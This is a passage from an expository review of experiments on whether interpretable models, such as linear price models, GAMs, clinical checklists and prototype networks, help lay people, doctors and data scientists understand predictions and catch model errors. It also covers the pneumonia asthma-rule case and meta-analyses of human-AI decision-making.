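The effect was modest, however. The published variance tables imply that the estimates of people who saw the weights were about $37,000 closer to the model's price of $1.5 million in the first experiment, and about $6,700 closer to a price of roughly $150,000 in the second. Every group with a model gave higher estimates than the people without one, so just seeing the model's number seems to have raised estimates.

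The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People with no model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, the reverse of the result for ordinary apartments. Seeing the model's weights made no significant difference to how far people's estimates for this apartment departed from the model's prediction, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report that people who saw the weights estimated the price less accurately. These two results are hard to reconcile in the first experiment, because an estimate between the true price and the model's prediction gets closer to one as it gets further from the other. The invented apartment provides better evidence, though nobody knows what it would have sold for.

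### Estimating before seeing the model

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far the model changed their minds. Participants first estimated all twelve prices without knowing that a model would follow. They then went through the apartments again, saw their earlier estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final answer. If $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ the final one,

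$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

A person who starts at $0.8 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and ends at $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. Unlike deviation, weight of advice distinguishes a person who moved a long way toward the model from one who agreed with it from the start. But this version uses absolute differences, so a person who moves *away* from the model, from $0.8 million to $0.7 million, gets 0.25, the same as one who moves to $0.9 million.

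Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. In the appendix, however, showing the weights did have a significant effect when averaged over both numbers of features (p = 0.001), a result not discussed in the main text. The signs of the other test statistics imply that people who saw the weights moved further toward the model. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights had followed the model less. The safest conclusion is that showing the weights has no large and consistent effect on how closely people follow sound predictions, though it may have some effect.

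A separate group saw the same predictions under the label "Human Expert", and followed them about as closely as others followed the black box.

The results for the three-bathroom apartment also changed. People who saw the weights now corrected the mistake about as well as people who did not.

### Is information overload the cause?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the change is due to information overload, in which numbers on the screen take up attention that people would otherwise give to the case. Someone working through $350,000 per bathroom may not notice that three bathrooms is unusual for a one-bedroom apartment. In the third experiment, people looked at the apartment by itself first, so they could notice this before any weights appeared.

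They also suggest a second cause, anchoring, in which a number that a person already has in mind influences their estimate. In the first two experiments, participants made their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its prediction well, so the number on their screen was far too high. People with a black box seem to have assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed below its actual prediction and saw a more sensible number. In the third experiment, all participants instead saw their own first estimate of the price.

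The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and no longer asked participants to guess its prediction. Half of the participants saw a red warning above the unusual apartments, which pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take it into account. The two unusual apartments were the earlier one and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1.14 million.

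| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did people who saw weights correct the large mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates first | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warning for half of the participants | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected both prices less. They had made no guess of their own, so anchoring on one can't be the whole explanation. The warning improved estimates overall and left no significant difference between the clear model and the black box. This fits information overload, because people who have missed something should benefit most from having it pointed out.

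Other explanations remain possible. Nobody asked participants whether they had noticed the three bathrooms. Some may have noticed them but kept to the model because its formula visibly counted bathrooms and so seemed to account for them already. The warning would help these people too, since it also told them to take the layout into account. Two weights and a fixed adjustment also seem like too little information to call "overload".

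A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the warning reduced the effect of visible weights for the first apartment, but the apparent reduction for the smaller apartment may be due to chance. The evidence that estimating first helps comes from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in other ways, such as using three practice apartments instead of ten.

Both remedies have practical drawbacks. Asking a loan officer to write down an estimate before seeing the model takes time on every application. A warning requires a program that can recognize unusual cases. In the experiment, the researchers knew in advance which predictions were bad and put the warning only on those. A real detector would also flag unusual cases that the model gets right, and people might learn to ignore its warnings. It would also miss errors on cases that look ordinary, such as a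 patient whose record omits a decisive fact.

### How far the apartment results generalize

The participants were lay people who received a flat payment of $1.00 to $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy. Professionals with more at stake might read the weights more carefully. They may also know better which inputs to worry about, although most people have a rough idea of how much a bathroom adds to the price of a home.

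The evidence on error detection comes from one linear model and three unusual apartments, with at most two per experiment. All three had too many bathrooms for a single bedroom. Seeing the weights might make other kinds of mistakes easier to catch, such as a wrong entry for the square footage, because the reader could see how much of the price came from that entry. A decision tree or a rule list would also show its omissions differently.

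Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention other peculiarities of their models. The smaller one used only two of the eight facts, and people who saw this may have thought it too crude to follow. The larger one gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to compensate for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and some people may have taken this for an error. The experiments are therefore good evidence that visible weights don't reliably help people catch mistakes, but they don't show that visible weights usually do harm.

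### Other transparent models, hidden and revealed

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a GAM. The 280 participants, recruited on Prolific, used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles a scheme would rent out in a given hour. About half saw the model's six curves beforehand. All participants learned that the model's average error was 80 bikes, and they could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy.

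In two of the three versions of the task, participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model for all twenty predictions. Of those who saw the curves, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.72). Allowing participants to adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

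People who had seen the curves made an average error of 108.8 bikes, compared with 115.9 for those who had not. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but the group that had seen the curves did better in all three versions of the task. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that a reliable test of such a small effect would need about 1,300 people, so their study does not settle whether the curves helped slightly. Any benefit may have had little to do with judging the model, because a curve of rentals against temperature also teaches people about bike rentals, which is useful even to someone who rejects the model. The study provides little evidence about error detection, because participants saw the curves before the task and the researchers did not plant a large mistake for them to find.

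Transparency can also make people less willing to follow good advice. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave laboratory participants advice on a forecasting task from a simple algorithm that was optimal for the task. One group also received an accurate explanation of the principles behind the algorithm. These participants understood the procedure better, but they valued the advice less, used it less and performed worse.

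In *The risk of algorithm transparency* (2022), Lehmann and colleagues gave participants identical advice from algorithms of different complexity. Participants' use of the advice depended less on how complex the algorithm was than on whether they thought its complexity suited the task. Those who considered it too simple used its advice much less. This complicates the case for small models, because the features that make a points score easy to read may also make it look too crude for a serious decision. A hospital could respond by showing staff how accurate the score has been, but the experiments did not test whether that is enough.

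Seeing a model seems to help more when people can also change it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), people worked in a team with a machine, which in some conditions was controlled by a readable decision tree. Teams did somewhat better when people could modify the tree than when they could only look at it. People who were more familiar with decision trees also earned more points for their team, which fits Sokol and Vogt's emphasis on background knowledge. However, the study was small, and teams with a black box could still outperform teams with a readable tree.

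A pilot for the apartment study's third experiment gave one more sign of a benefit. People estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it, but they had already seen the model price earlier apartments. Those with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates closer to its predictions than the other groups did, apparently because they had learned its prices per bathroom and per square foot and begun to use them. This would make people more accurate on ordinary apartments even without the model, but it would also lead them to repeat the model's mistake on the apartment with three bathrooms.

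### Explanations of black boxes

Many more experiments have tested post-hoc explanations, but they can't settle whether transparent models help, because participants never see the model itself. Bell and colleagues also tested a SHAP chart, but did not ask participants to make their own decisions.

Results on decisions are mixed. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that people tended to be more accurate with an AI prediction, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation had a meaningful effect. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict which couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date, with advice from boosted trees. SHAP and LIME charts had no reliable effect on weight of advice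 (how far people moved their predictions toward the model's) and no detectable effect on accuracy.

Some explanations do help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two randomized experiments, one with factory workers looking for defective products and the other with radiologists looking for lung lesions. Some participants received only a score from the AI, while others also got a heatmap, a colored overlay marking the parts of the image that explained the score. The participants who got the heatmap performed better. A heatmap can point people to a spot they would otherwise overlook, which they can then check directly. A home buyer who sees how much weight a pricing model gives to bathrooms has nothing comparable to check.

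*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a more general account of when explanations help. An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains information about the right answer that the person does not already have. In a re-analysis of two earlier experiments, all three explanations improved people's ability to detect deceptive text. Explanations did little for people who judged whether a text was positive or negative, and gave them little information they lacked. Before running an experiment, researchers could therefore check where people go wrong without an explanation and whether the proposed display contains anything that would correct those errors.

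Explanations can also increase overreliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on incorrect recommendations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw its prediction with an explanation that a language model had written to persuade than when they saw the prediction alone.

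### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into an average effect. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which researchers measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Differences are expressed as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

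People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g$ = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were the better judges ($g$ = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

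Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments in which the AI came with an explanation and those in which it didn't, and they suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. This suggestion goes further than their evidence, because the experiments differed in many other respects, and the average effect would also be near zero if explanations helped in some settings and did harm in others. In this comparison, they also didn't examine whether people could read the model itself.

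In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same 74 papers, separating the experiments by whether participants learned the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive ($g$ = 0.30), but it was based on only 24 results and its margin of error included zero.

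The pattern makes sense because someone who sees both a model's reasoning and the outcome can gradually learn which kinds of reasoning to distrust. But participants in the apartment study couldn't learn this way. They saw real prices only in the practice round, where every one-bedroom apartment had a single bathroom, so they never saw the model overprice a one-bedroom apartment with extra bathrooms.

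But Berger and colleagues point out that the comparison is correlational, and a direct test did not confirm its result. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned both explanations and feedback, and found that combining them worked no better than their separate effects would predict. Feedback made people rely more on the AI's advice, but it also raised the share of answers that overshot the advice from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it from 3% to 7%. Each participant made only ten predictions that counted, and the outcome of a date is hard to predict, so this may have been a poor setting for learning from feedback. Still, it is the only one of these studies that deliberately varied both explanations and feedback.

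The newest synthesis is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. It repeats the main result: people did better with AI than alone ($g$ = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone ($g$ = −0.35). This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, the analysis of explanations was exploratory, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data with only small checks by the authors. The synthesis also excludes simple predictive models, and a chatbot's account of its answer is very different from a printed rule list, so the result hardly bears on points scores, trees or GAMs.

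### Why understanding and good decisions come apart

A person can decide well without understanding the model. In the bicycle study, anyone who accepted every prediction would have had an average error of around 80 bikes, while the participants' average error was 112. Sixty-eight participants had a smaller average error than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. But most participants would have done better by accepting the predictions unchanged.

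When a model is accurate, even a person who is good at spotting its mistakes can make decisions worse by overruling it. Suppose that a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and that someone who has studied it overrules six of the ten wrong predictions and nine of the 90 right ones. She is six times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a right one, yet the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 87. To improve on the model, she would have to be more than nine times as likely. If the model got only 60 cases right, the same skill would raise the total from 60 to 78. This is one reason why people add more to a weak model than to a strong one, and why a display that encourages them to question predictions can help in one hospital and do harm in another.

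Understanding a model can also fail to produce good decisions. Participants with the clear two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but this didn't tell them what the apartment was worth. To catch the model's mistake, they had to notice that the formula left out bedrooms, remember that this apartment had only one, and judge that buyers would care. Forward simulation doesn't test any of these steps. People in the forecasting experiment understood their algorithm but wrongly concluded that something so simple could not be good.

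In the apartment study, the researchers themselves made the best use of the weights. They read the formula, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed an apartment to expose the fault. They say this would have been harder with a black box. They had time, technical training and a reason to look for weaknesses. A developer in the same position could have added a term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms before anyone relied on the model.

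## Studies with doctors and data scientists

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people. Advocates of transparent models can reply that these were the wrong people to test, because developers build the models for doctors, analysts and other trained users, who know the subject and have a reason to read carefully. The case that made GAMs attractive in medicine supports this reply, because in that case experts read a model and found something dangerous in it.

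### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team decided that they were too risky to use on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain this decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The team had also trained a less accurate but readable set of rules, and according to one of these rules, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

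Lipton recounts this pattern, which was real because intensive care had kept more of these patients alive. The neural networks had presumably picked it up too. The team knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt treatment, and a network could then have learned to recommend sending them home. The team went ahead with logistic regression, which also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

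Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It had a chart for each of 46 features and ten more for pairs of features, and it ranked patients slightly better than a random forest (an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846). The asthma pattern appeared again. Its chart is simple, with one level for patients without asthma and a lower one for patients with it. A reader can interpret this chart without looking at the others, because a GAM adds up its terms. Caruana and colleagues also center every chart on zero, so that an expert can delete one without biasing the predictions overall.

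### What the chart left out

The chart does not mark the pattern as dangerous. In the abstract of his talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that nobody needs a background in medicine to question the asthma rule. But the developers had to ask the project's doctors why it was there. The doctors thought it over and concluded from their hospital experience, not from the model, that the treatment probably explained it.

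Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on how people use the prediction. In slides from a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care. A hospital deciding who gets that care has to repair the model first.

Other charts in the model were harder to judge. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, but wanted to investigate further before removing these effects from the model. The risk curve for age jumped at 67 and 86. The researchers could see the exact ages on the chart but only guess at the reasons, such as retirement, or doctors treating patients over 85 differently.

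The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the dataset contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently, whoever entered the data had coded all normal rates as 0. A doctor might read the curve correctly and still wrongly conclude that heart rate makes no difference between 40 and 120.

Repairing a model takes judgment too. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The records can't show how far to raise it, because few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment.

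The asthma case shows that a transparent model can help its developers and the doctors they work with find a serious fault. Caruana and colleagues did not test whether other doctors would find it. They also fitted a GAM with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and showed the six terms that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. They write that people can fully "understand" such predictions, but this was the developers' own assessment.

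### Twelve doctors and eight charts

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors can interpret generalized additive models (GAMs). They argue that doctors often have no time to check an explanation for every patient. With a GAM, doctors could review the charts once, remove the bad ones, and then use the predictions without checking each of them. This works only if doctors can read the charts and agree on which ones are bad.

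The researchers trained a GAM on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether a patient would die in hospital. Twelve doctors from the anesthesiology and intensive-care department of University Hospital Münster in Germany watched a ten-minute video about machine learning and GAMs, then answered a questionnaire about eight charts from the model. Four charts showed a curve for a single feature, and four showed a colored surface for a pair of features. The researchers judged that half of each kind agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

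For each chart, the doctors read off the risk for a given value and found a value that produced a given risk. They then answered yes or no to three to five statements about the chart, such as one linking a breathing rate of about 20 per minute to the lowest risk. They also said whether they would include the chart in the final model and how certain they were that they understood it.

| Group | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly | Median certainty |
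|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with a scientific background (4) | 89% | 82% | certain |
| Medical specialists (4) | 100% | 89% | between "certain" and "slightly uncertain" |
| Medical residents (4) | 84% | 78% | slightly uncertain |
| All (12) | 91% | 83% | certain |

The "slightly uncertain" in the last column may be a misprint for "slightly certain". If it isn't, the specialists' median would mean that none of their 32 answers fell on the two options between "slightly uncertain" and "certain". Either way, the doctors with a scientific background were the most confident group but judged fewer statements correctly than the specialists.

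The doctors' average of 83% is a good result after ten minutes of instruction, and it supports the view that training matters. But guessing would get half the statements right, so if the doctors guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer to only about two-thirds of them. Hegselmann and colleagues note that many answers were wrong and that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the charts.

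The statements were about what the charts displayed. The doctors had no "cannot infer" option, so the study can't show whether they would make the same mistakes as lay people about unspecified information. The charts also gave risk in log-odds, and no question required the doctors to convert a value into a probability.

### Did complicated charts cause more mistakes?

The doctors judged statements about surfaces roughly as accurately as statements about curves, so the scores do not strongly support Hegselmann and colleagues' conclusion that the interpretability of a GAM depends on how complicated its charts are. Whether a chart agreed with medical knowledge made no large difference either. When the doctors read off values, they had the most trouble with curves for a standard deviation, such as how much a patient's breathing rate had varied over 48 hours. Each chart had its own statements,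 so harder statements about the simple charts could have hidden an effect of chart complexity.

The evidence for the conclusion comes mainly from the doctors' comments. Seven complaints were about surfaces with weak colors and no clear borders, and seven were about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a feature. Others were about odd behavior at extreme values and steps too narrow to find with the cursor.

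The researchers had the same difficulties when they chose the charts. On many surfaces, they could not find the highest and lowest points or tell whether the pattern contradicted medical knowledge. From the model's 68 charts, they selected eight that contained relevant medical information and left out some that made no sense, such as the standard deviation of a patient's height. The doctors therefore saw some of the clearer charts.

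Those 68 were already a heavy reduction. A GAM with all 714 original features reached an AUC of 0.872, but reviewing it would have meant looking at 714 curves and more than 254,000 surfaces. The reduced version used in the study reached 0.850. Some of its charts also covered the same information. A patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, had one curve for the total and others for its components, so nobody could judge any of these curves separately.

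### Reading a chart and deciding whether to keep it

The doctors disagreed almost completely about which charts to include. Hegselmann and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. For the twelve doctors it was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.10. It was 0.21 among the doctors with a scientific background, but there were only four of them, so this figure could also be due to chance.

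Alpha can also be close to 0 when nearly everyone gives the same answer to every question, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement. But Hegselmann and colleagues report that the doctors did disagree. Some included many charts and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only the ones that matched their medical knowledge. The researchers had expected low agreement because the question gave no standard for including a chart.

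The result makes sense because the two tasks require different knowledge. A doctor can judge whether a breathing rate of 35 goes with a lower risk than a rate of 30 by comparing two points on a curve. To decide whether to keep the curve, the doctor has to work out, with little help from the chart, why the risk falls and whether a true but misleading pattern would do harm in this use. The patients with a rate of 35 may have received more treatment, there may have been very few of them, or the effect may be real and unfamiliar.

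If hospitals used this kind of review, equally competent doctors could therefore turn the same GAM into quite different models. A group might do better than individuals. In the pneumonia project, the developers and doctors found the cause of the asthma pattern in a meeting. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest regular reviews by a mixed team, but they have not tested whether such a team would decide more consistently.

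### Data scientists and planted faults

Doctors know about disease but may know little about how people collect and code data, and the reverse is true of data scientists. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied whether data scientists could use standard tools to find common faults in a dataset. Caruana, a proponent of GAMs, was one of the researchers.

The researchers started from census records that people often use to practice predicting whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, and added faults that data scientists had described in interviews. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. Developers often fill in missing values with the average. Because only high earners received the false age, the predicted chance of a high income jumped at 38.

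Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model in person. Six used a GAM, and five used a black-box boosted-tree model with SHAP charts. Each got a printed tutorial. Kaur and colleagues counted an issue as found if the person expressed any confusion or suspicion, or said it needed more testing.

| Issue | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| False age of 38 for some high earners | 4 |
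| One type of employer under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Whether a model from 1994 data would still work | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions too few to guide improvements | 8 |

Finding the last two issues required little use of the charts, because the researchers asked about them almost directly. The other four were faults in the data that a careful reader might have spotted in a chart, but participants found them in only 11 of 44 opportunities. Even so, participants on average rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

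These counts combine the two tools, so they don't show how often people with the GAM missed a fault. One GAM user noticed that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and, without knowing why, wrote that it made sense. The same person said of the tool, "It's very transparent, and that makes me trust it more". Another GAM user complained that the tool provided charts without any interpretation. The comments about trusting a tool because it was public and popular came from SHAP users. People therefore overtrusted both tools, but there were too few participants to tell which tool caused more overtrust.

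### Where the GAM did better than SHAP

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. They showed some respondents charts with the feature names rearranged to make the least important features appear the most important.

GAM users answered more of the four factual questions about the charts correctly than SHAP users, were more confident that they understood the charts, and found the task less demanding. These advantages appeared with both the normal and the manipulated charts. The manipulated charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, and among those who saw them, GAM users were more skeptical than SHAP users. These results support Rudin's preference for transparent models, although the two groups worked with different models as well as different charts. Kaur and colleagues could not compute SHAP charts for the GAM, so they used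 SHAP to explain boosted trees with similar accuracy.

The GAM did not make people noticeably more careful about using the model. Across all the groups, 18% gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy and 14% were neutral, so about two-thirds thought it more or less ready. These ratings did not differ significantly between the GAM and SHAP, or between the normal and manipulated charts. Few people said they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool. Many relied on experience or on the accuracy figures, and some made up explanations to fit whatever the charts showed.

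Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial. Expertise helped, since the more experienced data scientists were less likely to favor deployment when the charts were nonsensical, but a general background in machine learning was not enough. *Gamut*, which tested an interactive GAM display with professional data scientists, found that they interpret models for different reasons and often have to trade simplicity against completeness, so one chart may not suit even this audience.

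### Equally accurate GAMs with contradictory curves

A reader who understands every curve in a GAM still knows only about that GAM. Another one, trained on the same records and just as accurate, may have different curves. Suppose that in a clinic's records every smoker has a chronic cough and nobody else does. These three models then make identical predictions for everybody in the records:

| | Points for smoking | Points for cough | Total with both | Total with neither |
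|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model C | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

A doctor who reads model C correctly will see that a cough lowers the predicted risk. But the records contain no evidence of this, because everyone in them who has a cough also smokes. For a new patient with only a cough, the models give 0, 2 and −1 points. In real data, related features rarely match perfectly, but they often match closely enough for several sets of curves to be about equally accurate.

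Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found such contradictions in practice. They compared several programs for fitting GAMs on datasets that included records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Three GAMs predicted reoffending about equally well, but race made almost no difference in one and clearly mattered in the other two. One of those two gave no weight to the length of a defendant's stay, while the other predicted a much higher risk for longer stays.

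Part of the reason is the order in which a program uses the features. The usual version of the explainable boosting machine, a popular program, builds its curves in many small steps and takes the features in turn, so each one can account for part of the outcome. Chang and colleagues also made a greedy version, which always picks the feature that reduces the error most. A strong feature can then absorb the effect of a weaker, related one. On the Florida data, the greedy version showed little or no effect of race and the usual version showed a larger one, although their overall prediction error differed by only about 0.5%.

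A model with a flat curve for race may still treat defendants of different races differently, because it can pick up the effect of race through correlated features. An auditor who sees the flat curve may miss this. Chang and colleagues prefer programs that spread effects over many features, because these make possible bias easier to notice, but they admit there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes.

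The choice of program also affects which faults a doctor can find. In one set of intensive-care records, somebody had replaced missing values of a lung-function measure with the average, 332. Staff usually didn't take this measurement in healthier patients, so the risk dropped sharply at exactly 332. Two programs displayed the drop. A third, which fits smooth curves, could not represent it and instead distorted the curve between about 300 and 600, so even an attentive doctor would have seen nothing odd at 332.

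Because many models are equally accurate, Rudin expects at least one of them to be simple. Having so many also makes it risky to learn about a disease from only one, so it is safer to fit several and see which patterns persist. In Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, regulators reached a similar view after seeing that three models of heart-attack risk ranked different features highest. A pattern that appears in several models can still mislead. The asthma pattern appeared in the rules, the logistic regression and the GAM because it came from the treatment patients had received.

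### Clinicians' opinions of simpler displays

Several recent studies with clinicians have collected opinions instead of testing what people understood. Alattal and colleagues report on a panel of clinicians, regulators and data scientists that the United Kingdom's medicines regulator brought together. After a short group tutorial, the panel saw outputs from a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, all trained on synthetic patient records. The regulators favored simpler models if performance was comparable. The clinicians cared more about overall performance and regulatory approval than about technical details. They also found LIME charts hard to interpret, although the data scientists had thought them simple.

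Nobody tested whether the panel understood the models, including the transparent one. The logistic regression came with a table showing how much each feature multiplies the odds. A history of angina or heart attack multiplied them by 53, which raises a risk of 10% to about 86%. Asking the panel about one such patient would have shown whether they knew this.

Alattal and colleagues also ran a pilot in which eight other clinicians diagnosed ten synthetic patients, saw the neural network's prediction with a LIME chart, and could then reconsider. The study reports higher trust and accuracy, along with concerns about overreliance. These results are weak evidence about transparent models, because the chart explained a black box. The effect of the explanation also can't be separated from that of the prediction, because the clinicians saw both together. The network was right about eight of the ten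 patients, while the clinicians' initial majority was right about six, so copying the network would have improved their results even without a chart.

Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, worked with 301 rules that predict the risk of arm swelling after breast cancer treatment. A program had extracted the rules from a group of neural networks. Thirty people, including AI experts, health professionals and caregivers, rated three displays for four patient profiles: the raw rules that applied to the patient, a radar chart of the contributing factors, and a list of factors with percentages. They rated the raw rules as clearly less interpretable and less useful than the other two displays. AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants.

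This fits Sokol and Vogt's argument that a readable format does not make a large model readable, even for specialists. But the participants only gave ratings, and Umbrico and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the simpler displays lose no accuracy. The displays rank factors by how often they occur in the rules for a patient, and the published formula has a flaw. Suppose seven rules of equal length and coverage apply to a patient, and a factor occurs once in each of $k$ of them. The formula then ranks factors by

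$$k \times \ln(7/k)$$

with the lowest value counting as most relevant. A factor in all seven rules gets 0 and comes first, as intended. But a factor in one rule gets 1.9 and one in three rules gets 2.5, so the rarer factor ranks higher. A rating of clarity would not reveal this problem.

### Rules and checklists written with language models

New systems use language models to write transparent models for medicine. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts a short program of if-then rules or weighted conditions, then revises it after seeing where it made mistakes. The finished program makes predictions without the language model. Xu and colleagues call the rules interpretable and auditable because anyone can inspect the code. But many doctors don't read computer programs, and the results the paper highlights are about predictive performance,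 not whether doctors understood the code or checked it successfully.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, a system that produces checklists meant for doctors to use without a computer. Every item counts for one point. A language model proposes items, and an ordinary program tests them on patient data and rejects those that predict poorly or repeat each other. Over eight prediction tasks, the checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.68 for FasterRisk, a program that produces scores with unequal points.

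Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four of the checklists with scores from FasterRisk and were told to assume that both predicted equally well. They preferred the checklists in 71% of judgments about ease of use at the bedside and 81% of judgments about which they would deploy. The reported p-values probably overstate the certainty, since the 72 judgments on each question came from only 18 people. The comparison did not measure how quickly or correctly the clinicians could apply a checklist, or what they thought it meant.

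An AgentScore checklist for patients with cystic fibrosis shows why this would be worth measuring. It uses FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the normal value. A patient gets one point for each item that applies, and two points mean high risk:

- FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from its best level in five years.
- FEV₁ is 50% or lower.
- FEV₁ is 30% or lower.
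- The patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 days at home.

Any clinician can count the points, but it is less obvious that a patient with an FEV₁ of 28% is high risk whatever the other answers are, because that one measurement satisfies two items. A patient at 45% needs one more item, and long antibiotic treatment alone is never enough. Asking the eighteen clinicians which single finding makes a patient high risk would have taken a minute, and the question has a correct answer.

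## Experiments on neural networks built to explain themselves

A checklist or a GAM needs features that mean something by themselves, such as age or lung function, but a single pixel in a photograph means little. For data like photographs, researchers build neural networks whose early layers are as opaque as any other network's but whose last stage people can inspect. Two common designs are prototype networks and concept bottleneck models.

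### How a prototype network works

ProtoPNet, an early and much-copied prototype network, identifies a bird in a photo by comparing parts of the photo with parts of its training photos. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, describe the steps. An ordinary image network first turns each patch of the photo into a list of numbers. The program then compares these lists with stored ones, called prototypes, each of which comes from a patch of a real training photo, such as the throat of one particular hummingbird. For each prototype it finds the closest patch in the new photo and converts the distance $d$ between the two lists into a similarity:

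$$s = \ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

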